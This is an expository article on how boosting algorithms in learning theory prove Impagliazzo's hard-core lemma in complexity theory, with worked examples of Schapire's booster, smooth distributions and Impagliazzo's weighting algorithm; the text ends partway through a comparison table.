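# Boosting algorithms as proofs of the hard-core lemma

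## Mild hardness, weak learning and hard-core sets

Boosting is a machine learning technique that combines many prediction rules, each only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, into one rule that is almost always right. The hard-core lemma is a theorem in computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. It concerns functions that small computing devices get right on most inputs but not on all. For every such function, there is one fixed and fairly large set of inputs on which all sufficiently small devices do little better than guess. Klivans and Servedio's *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets* (1999) showed that boosting and the lemma rest on the same argument. Boosting algorithms prove hard-core lemmas, and the original proof of the lemma is itself a boosting algorithm.

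### Circuits and δ-hardness

Both subjects start from a target function f, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n bits. With n = 20, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes the n bits as input and outputs the value of one designated gate. *Hardness vs. Randomness* (de Boer, 2024) defines a circuit's size as its number of gates, which serves as a measure of computational effort. Any n-bit function can be computed exactly by a circuit with on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates, so a function can only be hard relative to a limit on circuit size.

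A function f is δ-hard for size s if every circuit of size at most s is wrong on at least a fraction δ of all inputs. In symbols, with x uniformly random among the 2ⁿ inputs,

Pr[C(x) = f(x)] ≤ 1 − δ for every circuit C of size at most s.

The value of δ cannot exceed one half, because a circuit that always outputs the more common answer is right on at least half the inputs. Mild hardness means a δ well below one half, such as 1%. If a 20-bit function is 1%-hard for size s, every circuit of size at most s gets at least 10,486 inputs wrong, though some circuits may be right on nearly all the rest.

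### Where the errors fall

The definition leaves open which inputs the circuits get wrong. *Amplifying Hardness* (2006), a set of Princeton lecture notes, contrasts two pictures. In one, the hardness is spread thinly over the whole domain: different circuits fail on different inputs, and every sizeable region is about as hard as every other. In the other, there is a particular set of inputs, of density roughly δ, on which no small circuit does appreciably better than guessing, while f may be very easy everywhere else. (The density of a set is the fraction of all inputs that it contains.)

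A hard set for a single circuit is easy to construct. As Kumar (2025) describes in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma*, one can take the inputs that the circuit gets wrong and add an equal number that it gets right. The resulting set has density at least 2δ, and the circuit is right on exactly half of it. But a second circuit with different errors may be right on the whole set. It is not obvious whether one set can be hard for all small circuits at once.

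A small case suggests why the errors of small circuits cannot be completely scattered. Suppose three circuits, each of size s/4, err on disjoint sets of inputs. At most one of them is wrong on any input, so their majority vote is always right. Taking the majority of three bits needs only a few extra gates, so unless s is tiny, the vote is a circuit of size less than s that computes f, and f is not δ-hard for size s. If f is δ-hard for size s, at least two of any three such circuits must therefore err on a common input, though this does not give a single set of inputs that is hard for all small circuits. The example also suggests that such a set will be hard only for circuits smaller than those in the assumption.

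### The hard-core lemma

Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995 that the common set always exists. A predictor has advantage γ if it is right with probability 1/2 + γ. Impagliazzo showed that if every circuit of size s gets f wrong on at least a fraction δ of inputs, then there is a set H, of density proportional to δ, on which no circuit of some smaller size s′ has advantage greater than γ. Such an H is called a hard-core set.

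The version that Kumar states takes in later improvements to the size bound. Suppose f is δ-hard for size s. Then for every γ between 0 and 1/2 there is a set H of density at least cδ such that

Every circuit C of size at most s′ = c · γ² s / log(1/δ) satisfies Pr[C(x) = f(x)] ≤ 1/2 + γ when x is uniformly random in H.

Here c is a positive constant independent of the other quantities, the logarithm is to base 2, and s lies between n and about 2ⁿ/n. The set H is chosen before the circuit C, so the same set must be hard for every circuit of size s′.

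With δ and γ both at 1%, the formula makes s′ about 66,000 times smaller than s, leaving out the constant. In exchange, the lemma strengthens the hardness from "wrong at least 1% of the time" to "right at most 51% of the time". Impagliazzo's original purpose was to give a new proof of Yao's XOR lemma, which shows how combining several copies of a mildly hard function makes a much harder one.

Conversely, if H has density 2δ and no circuit of size s′ has advantage above γ on it, then each such circuit is wrong on at least 2δ(1/2 − γ) of all inputs, which is nearly δ. A hard-core set is thus always a possible reason for mild hardness. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, 2026) says the surprising part of the lemma is that this is the only possible reason. The paper also records that Impagliazzo obtained a hard-core set of density δ and that Thomas Holenstein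 raised the density to 2δ in 2005. No larger density is possible in general, because a circuit that is wrong on exactly a fraction δ of all inputs is right on more than half of any set denser than 2δ.

### Weak and strong learning

Boosting grew out of a question about learning from examples. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, the learner receives inputs x drawn at random from a distribution D, each labelled with the correct answer f(x). The learner has no description of D, and all it knows about f beforehand is that it belongs to a given class. It must use the labelled examples to produce a predictor, which is judged by how often it is right on fresh inputs from D.

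For every f in the class, every distribution D and every target error δ > 0, a strong learner returns, with high probability, a predictor that is wrong with probability at most δ. Its running time is polynomial in the problem size and 1/δ. A weak learner must also work on every distribution, but its predictor needs only some advantage γ, which may shrink as the problem grows, though no faster than one over a polynomial.

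Michael Kearns and Valiant introduced weak learning in the late 1980s and asked whether it was really weaker than strong learning. Kearns (1988) called this the Hypothesis Boosting Problem in *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, a class project from that December. He observed that the problem concerns computing time rather than data, since weak learning takes essentially as many examples as strong learning when computing time is unlimited.

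There were reasons to expect that weak learning would not imply strong learning. Kearns and Valiant had shown that it does not on the uniform distribution, where efficient algorithms can learn the monotone functions (those for which switching an input bit from 0 to 1 never turns a 1 into a 0) weakly but not strongly. Kearns built another case from cryptography. The learner has to tell squares from non-squares modulo a product of two primes, which cryptographers assume to be infeasible without knowing the primes. Kearns added two special inputs with known answers and considered only distributions that give these inputs 1% of the weight. A learner that answers correctly on the special inputs and tosses a coin on the others is right 50.5% of the time, which is a small advantage over guessing, but any real improvement on that figure would break the assumption. Kearns concluded that a proof of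 equivalence would have to use the weak learner's guarantee on every distribution, not just on the one of interest.

Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that weak and strong learnability are equivalent by showing how to convert any efficient weak learner for a class of functions into an efficient strong one. Schapire also stated the contrapositive, that if no efficient learner can reach 99.9% accuracy on a class, then on some distribution none can do even slightly better than guessing.

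### Why a vote is not enough

*Lecture 20*, a set of MIT course notes, points out that a weak learner run many times on the same distribution may return the same predictor every time, in which case letting the resulting predictors vote does not boost it. Repetition guards against an unlucky sample but does not correct errors that the runs have in common.

Kearns gave an example with five input bits, where the correct answer is the first bit. Among the positive examples, 10111 has probability 0.51, 11011 and 11101 have probability 0.24 each, and 11110 has probability 0.01. The learner starts with the rule "answer 1 if all five bits are 1". Whenever a positive example has a 0 in some position, the learner drops that position from the rule, and it stops as soon as the rule accepts more than half of the positive examples. In a typical run, the first example is 10111, so the learner drops the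 second bit, finds that the new rule accepts 51% of the positives, and stops. Only 11110 can lead it to drop the fifth bit, and in nearly every run it stops before seeing that example. Although every run meets the requirement for a weak learner, a vote over any number of runs will almost certainly reject 11110, so its error on the positive examples stays at 0.01 or above.

Training the next predictor only on the last one's mistakes overcorrects. The negation of the first predictor, h₁, is correct on every input that h₁ gets wrong, so a weak learner may return that negation and add nothing new. Even if it returns something better, new inputs arrive without labels, so we cannot tell whether to use h₁ or its successor on them.

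Schapire's solution was to keep some of both kinds of input. The procedure calls the weak learner three times:

1. On the original distribution D, the learner returns h₁.
2. On a reweighted distribution D₂, which gives half the total weight to inputs that h₁ gets right and half to inputs that it gets wrong, the learner returns h₂.
3. On D₃, which is D restricted to the inputs where h₁ and h₂ disagree, the learner returns h₃.

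The final predictor is the majority vote of the three. On D₂ the predictor h₁ is right exactly half the time, so it has no advantage there, and any predictor that does have one must contain information that h₁ lacks. The learner can sample from D₂ using only the ordinary source of examples. It tosses a coin, then draws examples until it finds one that h₁ gets right (on heads) or wrong (on tails). This could take very long if h₁ is almost never wrong, but then h₁ is already good enough.

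If each of the three predictors has error at most a on its own distribution, the vote has error at most 3a² − 2a³ on D, which equals the error of a majority vote among three predictors that each have error a and make mistakes independently. Reweighting achieves this bound without assuming independence. One application lowers the bound only modestly, for instance from 0.4 to 0.352, but the improved procedure can then replace the weak learner in another application. Repeating this lowers the bound to 0.284, 0.197, 0.101, 0.028 and 0.002. These six levels of recursion call the original learner at most 3⁶ = 729 times.

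A booster is an algorithm that calls a weak learner once per round, each time on a reweighted distribution, and combines the outputs into a predictor with error at most δ.

### Measures, density and smooth distributions

Schapire also noted that for any function that polynomial-size circuits cannot compute, there is a distribution on which small circuits cannot even roughly approximate it. This comes close to the hard-core lemma, which Impagliazzo proved five years later, and Klivans and Servedio credit Schapire as the first to see the link. However, Schapire's remark does not limit how concentrated the distribution can be. The lemma guarantees a set that contains a definite fraction of all inputs, while a distribution produced by a booster might put most of its weight on a tiny fraction of them.

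Measures keep track of this. A measure M gives each input x a weight M(x) between 0 and 1, and its density is the average weight over all 2ⁿ inputs. A set is a measure whose weights are all 0 or 1, so its density is the fraction of inputs it contains, as before. Any measure with some positive weight defines a distribution that draws each input with probability proportional to its weight. Conversely, dividing every probability in a distribution D by the largest one gives the largest measure proportional to D.

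Take n = 2, so that there are four inputs, and the following distribution:

| Input x | Probability D(x) | Weight M(x) = D(x)/0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 01 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The weights add up to 2.5, so the density is 2.5/4 = 0.625. The largest probability gives the same number, since 0.4 is 1.6 times the uniform probability of 0.25, and 1/1.6 = 0.625. A distribution that put 0.97 on one input and 0.01 on each of the others would have a density of about 0.26, barely more than the 0.25 for a distribution on a single input.

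A distribution is smooth, with parameter d, if it gives no input more than 1/d times its uniform probability. By the calculation just made, this is equivalent to the corresponding measure having density at least d. *Amplifying Hardness* describes the uniform distribution as a mixture. If D has density d, then a uniformly random input is, with probability d, a draw from D, and otherwise a draw from some other distribution. Difficulty on D therefore contributes to difficulty on the uniform distribution in proportion to d, so it has little effect on the overall average when D is very concentrated.

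A measure is hard-core if no circuit of size s′ has advantage greater than γ on inputs drawn from the corresponding distribution. The lemma is usually proved by first finding such a measure and then extracting a set from it, including each input at random with probability proportional to its weight. Impagliazzo showed that some set extracted this way has the required density and is still hard-core, with the permitted advantage rising only from γ to 2γ.

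### The two theorems side by side

The contrapositive of the lemma resembles boosting. As Lu, Tsai and Wu (2011) describe it in *Complexity of Hard-Core Set Proofs*, if f has no hard-core set for small circuits, so that on each candidate set some small circuit has an advantage, then a single larger circuit comes close to computing f on the whole domain. They note that in Impagliazzo's proof the larger circuit is a weighted majority vote over a few of the small ones.

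| | Hard-core lemma, contrapositive | Boosting theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | For every measure of density at least d, some circuit of size s′ has advantage greater than γ | On every distribution, the weak learner returns a predictor with advantage γ |
| Combination | A circuit of size s built from circuits of size s′ | A predictor built from the weak learner's answers |
| Conclusion | The combined circuit is wrong on less than a fraction δ of all inputs | The combined predictor has error at most δ |

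The assumptions differ only in that an ordinary booster may call its weak learner on any distribution, while the lemma supplies good circuits only for dense measures. A booster that uses only smooth distributions removes this mismatch. Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) observe in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting* that all known proofs of the lemma fit the framework of smooth boosting.

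Gopalan and colleagues state the lemma in a form that covers both learning and hardness. For any class of predictors, error δ and advantage γ, either an average of some O(log(1/δ)/γ²) predictors from the class, cut off at a suitable threshold, is right with probability at least 1 − δ, or there is a measure of density at least 2δ on which no predictor in the class has advantage greater than γ. Learning theorists hope for the first case and complexity theorists for the second. Learning theorists also have to find the predictors in reasonable time from labelled examples, whereas the lemma only requires that they exist.

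## How a boosting algorithm proves that a hard-core set exists

A booster proves the hard-core lemma by contradiction. If a δ-hard function had no hard-core measure, the booster could combine small circuits into one that computes the function too accurately for it to be δ-hard. Schapire's procedure with three calls to the weak learner is enough to prove a weak version of the lemma.

### A proof in three rounds

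Suppose a function f is 36%-hard for size s, but on every measure of density at least 0.28, some circuit of size s′ = (s − 4)/3 has advantage greater than 0.1, meaning its error on that measure is below 40%. Schapire's procedure can then use these circuits in place of a weak learner's answers.

The first distribution is uniform and has density 1, so there is a circuit h₁ with error below 40% on it. The second distribution, D₂, gives half its weight to the inputs that h₁ gets wrong. Because f is 36%-hard, those inputs make up at least 36% of the total, so none of them has more than 0.5/0.36 ≈ 1.39 times its uniform probability. The density of D₂ is therefore at least 0.72, and there is a circuit h₂ with error below 40% on D₂. The third distribution is uniform over the inputs where h₁ and h₂ disagree. Over all inputs, h₁ is wrong on between 36% and 40%, and h₂ is wrong on at least 36%. Combined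 with h₂'s error below 40% on D₂, these bounds imply that the two circuits disagree on at least 28% of all inputs. The third distribution therefore has density at least 0.28, and there is a circuit h₃ with error below 40% on it.

The majority vote of the three is wrong on at most 3(0.4)² − 2(0.4)³ = 35.2% of inputs. Computing the majority of three bits takes four gates, so the whole circuit has size 3s′ + 4 = s. But every circuit of size s is wrong on at least 36% of inputs, so the supposition must be false. Therefore, some measure of density at least 0.28 is hard-core for size s′ with γ = 0.1.

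The argument uses the hardness of f twice, first to keep the distributions from becoming too concentrated and then to produce the contradiction at the end. The error rises only from 36% on all inputs to 40% on the hard-core measure. Starting from an error of 1% takes many more rounds.

### The general theorem

Klivans and Servedio proved the same result for any booster that satisfies three conditions when it starts from the uniform distribution, with target error δ and advantage γ:

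- It calls the weak learner at most T times.
- Every distribution that it constructs is smooth with parameter d, so the corresponding measure has density at least d.
- Its final predictor is a circuit of size u that takes the outputs of the T weak predictors as its inputs.

Given such a booster and a function f that is δ-hard for size s, there is a measure of density at least d on which no circuit of size

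s′ = (s − u)/T

has advantage greater than γ. The proof has four steps:

1. Assume that there is no such measure. Then for every measure of density at least d, some circuit of size s′ has advantage greater than γ.
2. Every smooth distribution corresponds to a measure of density at least d, so every smooth distribution has such a circuit too.
3. Run the booster from the uniform distribution with a target error just below δ. Whenever it calls its weak learner on a distribution, hand it the circuit that step 2 provides for that distribution. There is always one to hand over, because the booster constructs only smooth distributions.
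4. After at most T rounds, the booster outputs a circuit with error below δ. This circuit contains at most T circuits of size s′ and a combining circuit of size u, so its size is at most T·s′ + u = s. That contradicts the δ-hardness of f.

Since the booster cannot finish, it must at some point construct a distribution on which no circuit of size s′ has the required advantage. *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (2009) concludes that f is hard-core on one of the measures the booster constructs. That measure may depend on the circuits the booster received in earlier rounds, so a single function can have several hard-core measures.

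### A weak learner that only has to exist

In this proof, the weak learner is only a rule that assigns a circuit to each smooth distribution. The circuits exist by assumption, so the time needed to find them does not matter. The number of examples does not matter either, because f is a fixed function on finitely many inputs and the proof can use all of its values at once.

The booster can also be far less reliable than one used for learning, where the probability of failure must be small. Many boosters estimate errors from random samples, and an unlucky sample can spoil a run. Klivans and Servedio require only a nonzero probability that a run uses only smooth distributions and ends with an accurate predictor. Even one success in a billion runs is enough, because the contradiction requires only that the circuit output by a successful run exists.

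Barak, Hardt and Kale point out in *The Uniform Hardcore Lemma via Approximate Bregman Projections* that the final circuit that boosting produces may depend on information that is hard to compute, and that there may be no single efficient algorithm that produces the circuits for all input lengths. Circuits can have such information built in, so the proof reaches a contradiction only if f is hard for circuits, not just for efficient algorithms. Lu and colleagues note that the standard proofs of the lemma need this assumption even when the goal is only a set that is hard for algorithms.

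### What each round costs

According to Barak and colleagues, a booster yields a useful hard-core set only if its measures have high density and it finishes in few rounds. The density carries over directly to the hard-core measure. The number of rounds determines how much smaller s′ is than s.

Ignoring constant factors, their own booster takes T = ln(1/δ)/γ² rounds and combines the circuits by a simple majority vote. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, T is 4.605/0.0025, or about 1,840 rounds. If f is 1%-hard for circuits of a billion gates, the theorem yields a measure that is hard-core for circuits of about 540,000 gates.

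The combining circuit hardly affects this figure. Rubinfeld and Forbes (2012), in *Lecture 21*, use the fact that a majority circuit's size is proportional to its number of inputs. For 1,840 inputs, fewer than 20,000 gates are enough, which lowers s′ by only about ten.

The result is much more sensitive to γ than to δ, as these values for s = 10⁹ illustrate:

| Hardness δ | Advantage γ | Rounds T | Size s′ |
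|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1,842 | 543,000 |
| 0.01% | 5% | 3,684 | 271,000 |
| 1% | 2.5% | 7,368 | 136,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 46,052 | 21,700 |

Making δ a hundred times smaller only doubles the number of rounds, while halving γ quadruples it. At γ = 0.01%, the formula gives about 460 million rounds. The majority circuit alone would then need more than a billion gates, too many for the theorem to guarantee anything.

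Blanc and colleagues trace the loss of size in all known proofs to the same cause: the large circuit has to contain many small ones. If it contains q circuits of equal size, each can have at most s/q gates. With this method, the only way to improve s′ substantially is to find a booster that needs fewer rounds. (Whether a different kind of proof could avoid the loss is a separate question.)

### Why the distributions must be smooth

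If a booster constructs a distribution of density below d, the assumption in step 1 provides no circuit for it, and the run cannot continue. If we instead assumed that for every distribution, however concentrated, some small circuit has an advantage, the proof would work with any booster, but it would show only that a hard distribution exists, without any lower limit on its density.

A hard distribution cannot be concentrated on a few inputs, because a circuit can have the answers to those inputs built in. MIT's *Lecture 21 (Part 1)* gives this as the reason even the existence of a hard distribution is not trivial. Each input by itself is easy for some circuit, so the inputs have to be hard collectively.

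If n = 40 in the example with s′ = 540,000, a circuit of size s′ can memorise about 13,500 answers. Recognising one particular 40-bit input takes 39 two-input AND gates, and one OR gate adds it to a list of inputs with the answer 1. The whole list can share the 40 NOT gates needed. A 20-bit function would be too small for this example, since some circuit with far fewer than a billion gates computes it exactly.

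The circuit can store the answers for only 10% of the weight, give the more common answer on the rest, and still be right at least 10% + 45% = 55% of the time. So the uniform distribution on a set of fewer than about 135,000 inputs is never hard-core for this s′ with γ = 0.05.

This limit is very weak, however. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit inputs, so a set of 135,000 contains only one in eight million of them, while a hard-core set of density 1% contains 11 billion. Hardness on a distribution rules out extreme concentration, but the density it guarantees is far below δ, so the booster has to guarantee density δ by other means.

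Without that guarantee, the hard distribution would not explain why f is mildly hard. Suppose that f is unpredictable on one input in a million and equal to 0 everywhere else. Then f may well be hard on a distribution concentrated on those rare inputs, but a circuit that always outputs 0 is right on at least 99.9999% of all inputs. In *Boosting and hard-core set constructions*, Kale (2007) therefore describes smoothness as necessary for any booster used to construct hard-core sets.

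### From a measure to a set

We turn the resulting measure M into a set S by including each input x independently with probability M(x). With the four-input measure in the previous section, S always contains 00, and it contains 01 with probability 3/4, 10 with probability 1/2 and 11 with probability 1/4, so its average size is 2.5. *Amplifying Hardness* starts from a distribution and includes x with probability d·2ⁿ times its probability under that distribution, which is never more than 1 because the distribution is smooth.

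Rubinfeld and Forbes describe the procedure as randomised rounding. They justify it by a Chernoff bound, which limits how far a sum of many independent random terms is likely to stray from its average. Fix a circuit C of size s′ and give it one point for each input in S that it gets right and minus one for each that it gets wrong. Write |M| for the total weight of the measure and |S| for the number of inputs in S. Since C has advantage at most γ on M, its average score is at most 2γ|M|. To have advantage greater than 2γ on S, it would need a score above 4γ|S|. As |S| is almost always very close to |M|, the score would have to exceed its average by about 2γ|M|. The probability of this is at most roughly

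e^(−2γ²|M|).

This calculation covers one circuit chosen in advance, but S must be hard for every circuit of size s′. By a union bound, the probability that at least one circuit does too well on S is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual circuits. According to Kumar, there are s′^O(s′) such circuits. The Chernoff bound is small enough to offset this number when |M| is large.

In the running example, each gate has one of three types and takes its inputs from fewer than 550,000 wires, so there are at most about 10^(6.5 million) different circuits. A measure of density 1% has a total weight of about 11 billion, so the probability that a given circuit does too well is below 10^(−22 million). The sum of these probabilities over all circuits is below 10^(−15 million). In about half of all draws, S is at least as large as its average size. So there must be a set that contains 1%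 of all inputs and on which no circuit of size s′ is right more than 60% of the time.

The same calculation fails for a set small enough to memorise. With a total weight of 135,000, the bound for a single circuit would be about e^(−675), far too large to offset the number of circuits.

Doubling the permitted advantage, here from 5% to 10%, leaves a convenient margin, but a smaller increase would be enough if |M| were large enough. Rubinfeld and Forbes start from a measure with half the desired advantage. To obtain a set with γ = 5%, one would therefore start from a measure for γ = 2.5%, for which the table lists 7,368 rounds and an s′ of 136,000. *On Yao's XOR-Lemma* (Goldreich, Nisan and Wigderson, 1995) states the lemma directly for sets and allows the density to fall short of δ by a vanishing proportion. The sampling argument shows that a random draw has a good chance of producing a hard-core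 set, but it does not identify a particular one.

### What Schapire had already shown

Schapire, whom Klivans and Servedio credit with first seeing the link, had derived hard distributions for functions that no family of polynomial-size circuits computes exactly. Each such function has a sequence of distributions, one for each input length n, such that for all polynomials p and q, there are infinitely many n for which no circuit of size q(n) has advantage 1/p(n) on the distribution for that n.

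The proof already used a weak learner that only has to exist. Suppose that, for some fixed k, every distribution has a circuit of size nᵏ with advantage 1/nᵏ. An exhaustive search through all circuits of that size is then a weak learner, though it takes exponential time. Schapire boosted it until the error on the uniform distribution was below 2⁻ⁿ. Since each input has probability 2⁻ⁿ, a predictor with a smaller error makes no mistakes. The boosted predictor's size grows only polynomially with n and the logarithm of 1/error, which is about n here. The predictor is therefore a polynomial-size circuit that computes the function exactly, which contradicts the assumption that no such circuit exists. Schapire remarked that the argument depends only on the size of the final predictor, not on the time needed to find it.

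With n = 40 and γ = 0.05, the formula used above gives about 11,100 rounds to remove every error by reaching an error of 2⁻ⁿ, only six times as many as for an error of 1%. But Schapire's assumption is too weak to yield a useful density. It guarantees only that small circuits make some mistakes, which may fall within a vanishing fraction of the inputs. If they do, every hard-core measure must have a vanishing density too, because a circuit that is right almost everywhere has an advantage on any measure much denser than twice its error.

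Klivans and Servedio started from mild hardness, in which the errors make up a fraction δ of all inputs. They tracked the smoothness of the booster's distributions as well as the number of rounds, which let them guarantee the density of the hard distribution. Their theorem turns any booster for which both quantities are known into a proof of the hard-core lemma. They applied it to boosters that Yoav Freund had designed for learning from examples, and obtained a larger s′ than Impagliazzo had, but a somewhat lower density.

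## Impagliazzo's construction read as a boosting algorithm

Impagliazzo's own proof of the lemma did not start from a booster. An informal draft of it, dated 16 August 1994, appears in the conference volume edited by Skyum (1994), *Complexity Theory*, and its reference list contains no work on boosting. But the proof builds an accurate circuit from weak ones, round by round, on reweighted inputs. Klivans and Servedio wrote out the published 1995 version as an algorithm, which they called IHA, and showed that it is a booster for the uniform distribution. (The 1995 paper also reports a second proof, by Noam Nisan, which uses a minimax argument and constructs nothing.)

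### Reducing weights instead of discarding inputs

The draft begins with an easier kind of problem, in which anyone can recognise a correct solution. One example is inverting a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to run backwards. One can check a proposed answer by running the function forwards.

Suppose that for every large enough set of inputs, some small circuit solves at least 10% of the set. We can start with a circuit for the whole domain, discard the inputs it solves, find another circuit for the rest, and repeat. After 44 rounds, less than 1% of the inputs are left. A larger circuit can then try all 44 small circuits on any input and output the first answer that passes the check.

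This does not work for yes/no questions, because an answer of 0 or 1 does not show whether it is right. The larger circuit has no way to select a correct small circuit on a given input, so it has to take a vote. If the first circuit is right on an input but later circuits are wrong, the vote can still come out wrong. Impagliazzo solved this by gradually lowering the weight of an input as the correct votes on it gain a lead, and setting it aside only when the lead reaches what he called a "comfort level".

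### The algorithm

IHA works under the assumption that, for every measure of density at least δ, some circuit of size s′ has advantage γ on that measure. For each input x, it keeps a count N(x), which is the number of circuits so far that are right on x minus the number that are wrong.

1. Give every input the weight M(x) = 1.
2. If the density of M is below δ, stop and output the majority vote of the circuits collected so far.
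3. Otherwise, take a circuit of size at most s′ that is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ on inputs drawn in proportion to M.
4. Update N(x) for every input, adding 1 if the new circuit is right on x and subtracting 1 if it is wrong.
5. Reset the weights by the rule below and return to step 2.

The new weight depends only on the current lead:

- M(x) = 1 if N(x) ≤ 0
- M(x) = 1 − γδN(x) if N(x) is between 0 and 1/(γδ)
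- M(x) = 0 if N(x) ≥ 1/(γδ)

With γ = 1/6 and δ = 0.1, the product γδ is 1/60. An input's lead is the number of correct votes on it minus the number of wrong ones. The input has full weight when its lead is zero or negative. Each vote of lead lowers the weight by 1/60, so the weight reaches zero at a lead of 60. A lead of 15 gives a weight of 0.75, however many rounds there have been. An input whose weight has reached zero regains weight if later circuits get it wrong often enough to bring its lead back below 60.

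### Why the output is accurate

The majority vote is wrong on x only if N(x) ≤ 0, counting ties as errors, and every such input has weight 1. The density of M is the average weight, so it is at least the fraction of inputs on which the vote is wrong. When the density falls below δ, the error is below δ too.

When the density falls below the threshold δ in step 2, the assumption no longer supplies a circuit, so the loop cannot continue. At that point, the vote also errs on less than a δ fraction of inputs. If the vote is a circuit of size at most s, this contradicts the δ-hardness of f and proves the lemma.

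### Why the loop ends

To bound the number of rounds, the proof assigns a score to each input in each round. The score of an input x is the weight x had when the algorithm chose that round's circuit, with a minus sign if the circuit is wrong on x. MIT's *Lecture 20* from 2012 arranges the scores in a table with a row for each input and a column for each round, and compares the column sums with the row sums.

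In each round, the circuit is right on at least a fraction 1/2 + γ of the total weight and wrong on the rest, so that round's column sums to at least 2γ times the total weight. Since the loop runs only while the density is at least δ, the average entry in each column is at least 2γδ.

The rows cannot have large sums. Rubinfeld and Forbes prove this with an "elevator argument", which the 1994 draft also used. They follow one input x and treat N(x) as the floor on which an elevator stands, starting from floor 0. A correct vote adds the current floor's weight to the row's sum and moves the elevator up one floor, while a wrong vote subtracts that weight and moves it down one floor.

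The number of trips up from floor k to floor k + 1 always differs by at most one from the number of trips down from k + 1 to k, so we can pair nearly all the upward trips with downward trips between the same two floors. In each pair, the trip up adds the weight of floor k to the total and the trip down subtracts the weight of floor k + 1. Neighbouring floors differ in weight by at most γδ, so each pair adds at most γδ. In i rounds there are at most i/2 pairs, which together add at most iγδ/2.

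The unpaired trips all go in the same direction. If the elevator ends below floor 0, they go down and only reduce the sum. If it ends above floor 0, there is one unpaired trip up from each floor from 0 to the one just below where it ends. Only floors below 1/(γδ) have any weight, and no weight exceeds 1, so these trips add at most 1/(γδ) to the sum.

Comparing the averages per input after i rounds gives

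2γδ · i ≤ 1/(γδ) + iγδ/2, and so i ≤ 2/(3γ²δ²).

Back-and-forth movement in the lead contributes at most γδ/2 per round, a quarter of what the circuits must achieve on average. The rest must come from lasting gains in the lead, which are limited for each input. The draft in Skyum expresses the same limit by noting that if the loop ran long enough, every input would have to reach the full lead, and the density would be zero.

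The argument requires the weight to fall gradually as N(x) rises. Suppose instead that the weight were 1 if N(x) ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise, and that h were right on two thirds of the inputs. After h has voted, only the inputs that h gets wrong have any weight, so the weak learner may return the negation of h, as it could when trained only on mistakes. The two votes then cancel on every input, the measure is uniform again, and the learner may return h once more. This cycle can repeat forever. In each cycle, an input that h gets right gains a full point when N(x) rises and loses nothing when N(x) falls, because its weight is then 0. Under the sloping rule with γ = 1/6 and δ = 0.1, the negation of h would be right on only 34% of the weight in round 2, so the learner could not return it.

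Other gentle slopes work as well. If each vote of lead lowers the weight by σ, the same comparison gives

i ≤ 1/(σ(2γδ − σ/2)).

The bound is finite for any σ below 4γδ and smallest at σ = 2γδ, where it equals 1/(2γ²δ²). Rubinfeld and Forbes use that steeper slope, as did Impagliazzo's draft. Both write the advantage on a scale twice as large, so their formulas look the same as the one above.

The bound grows with the square of 1/δ whichever slope is used. For δ = 1% and γ = 5%, it is about 2.7 million rounds, so a function that is 1%-hard for circuits of a billion gates is guaranteed to be hard-core only for circuits of fewer than 400 gates. The boosters in the next section depend much less on δ.

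### A run with three circuits

Divide the inputs into three equal regions A, B and C, ignoring that 2ⁿ is not divisible by three. Let h₁ be wrong exactly on A, h₂ exactly on B and h₃ exactly on C. Each circuit is right on two thirds of the inputs, so its advantage on the uniform distribution is 1/6. As before, γ = 1/6 and δ = 0.1.

| After round | Lead N on A, B, C | Weight on A, B, C, in sixtieths | Density |
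|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 60, 60, 60 | 1.000 |
| 1 (h₁) | −1, 1, 1 | 60, 59, 59 | 0.989 |
| 2 (h₂) | 0, 0, 2 | 60, 60, 58 | 0.989 |
| 3 (h₃) | 1, 1, 1 | 59, 59, 59 | 0.983 |
| 6 | 2, 2, 2 | 58, 58, 58 | 0.967 |
| 162 | 54, 54, 54 | 6, 6, 6 | 0.100 |
| 163 (h₁) | 53, 55, 55 | 7, 5, 5 | 0.094 |

The weights change only slightly, but enough to force the weak learner to return a new hypothesis. In round 2, h₁ is right on 118/178 of the weight, or 66.3%, just short of the required 66.7%. Both h₂ and h₃ are right on 119/178, or 66.9%. If the learner returns h₂, then only h₃ meets the requirement in round 3, with 67.4%.

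After round 3, every input has two correct votes and one wrong one, so the majority is right on every input. The algorithm continues because the density is still 98.3%. If the learner keeps returning the three circuits in the same order, each cycle of three rounds raises every lead by one and lowers every weight by 1/60. After 54 cycles, or 162 rounds, the density is exactly 0.1, which is not yet below δ, so the algorithm runs one more round and stops after round 163.

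By then it has collected 55 copies of h₁ and 54 copies each of h₂ and h₃. Any two of the three still outvote the third, so the 160 rounds after round 3 have not changed the vote's answer on any input.

The density is an upper bound on the error, but it can be much larger than the error. An input that the vote gets right by a single vote counts for 59/60, almost as much as one that it gets wrong. For the density to fall below 10% in this run, the average lead has to exceed 54. The rule therefore doesn't stop the algorithm until the vote is right by a wide margin on most inputs, although a margin of one is enough for the vote to be correct.

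The 2012 *Lecture 20* adds a second stopping condition, which ends the run as soon as the majority is right on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs. In this example, that would happen after round 3. The guaranteed bound stays the same, because in other cases the vote may not become accurate until the density has fallen. The extra condition does not affect the proof of the lemma, since no vote of the permitted size can be that accurate on a δ-hard function.

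The termination proof's bound is also loose. For these values of γ and δ, it is 2,400 rounds, about 15 times as many as the run takes. The proof assumes that each round has the smallest total weight that the loop permits, a density of 0.1, while the average density over this run is about 0.55. The steeper slope of 2γδ would halve every comfort level and end the run after 82 rounds.

### The parts of a booster

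All the boosters known to Klivans and Servedio shift weight towards the inputs on which earlier predictors did badly. IHA does so too, and its other parts also correspond to those of a booster:

| IHA | Booster |
|---|---|
| Weight 1 on every input | The initial distribution, here uniform |
| The assumption that every dense measure has a circuit with advantage γ | The weak learner |
| The measure M, rescaled to a distribution | The reweighted distribution for the round |
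| The circuit chosen in step 3 | The weak learner's answer |
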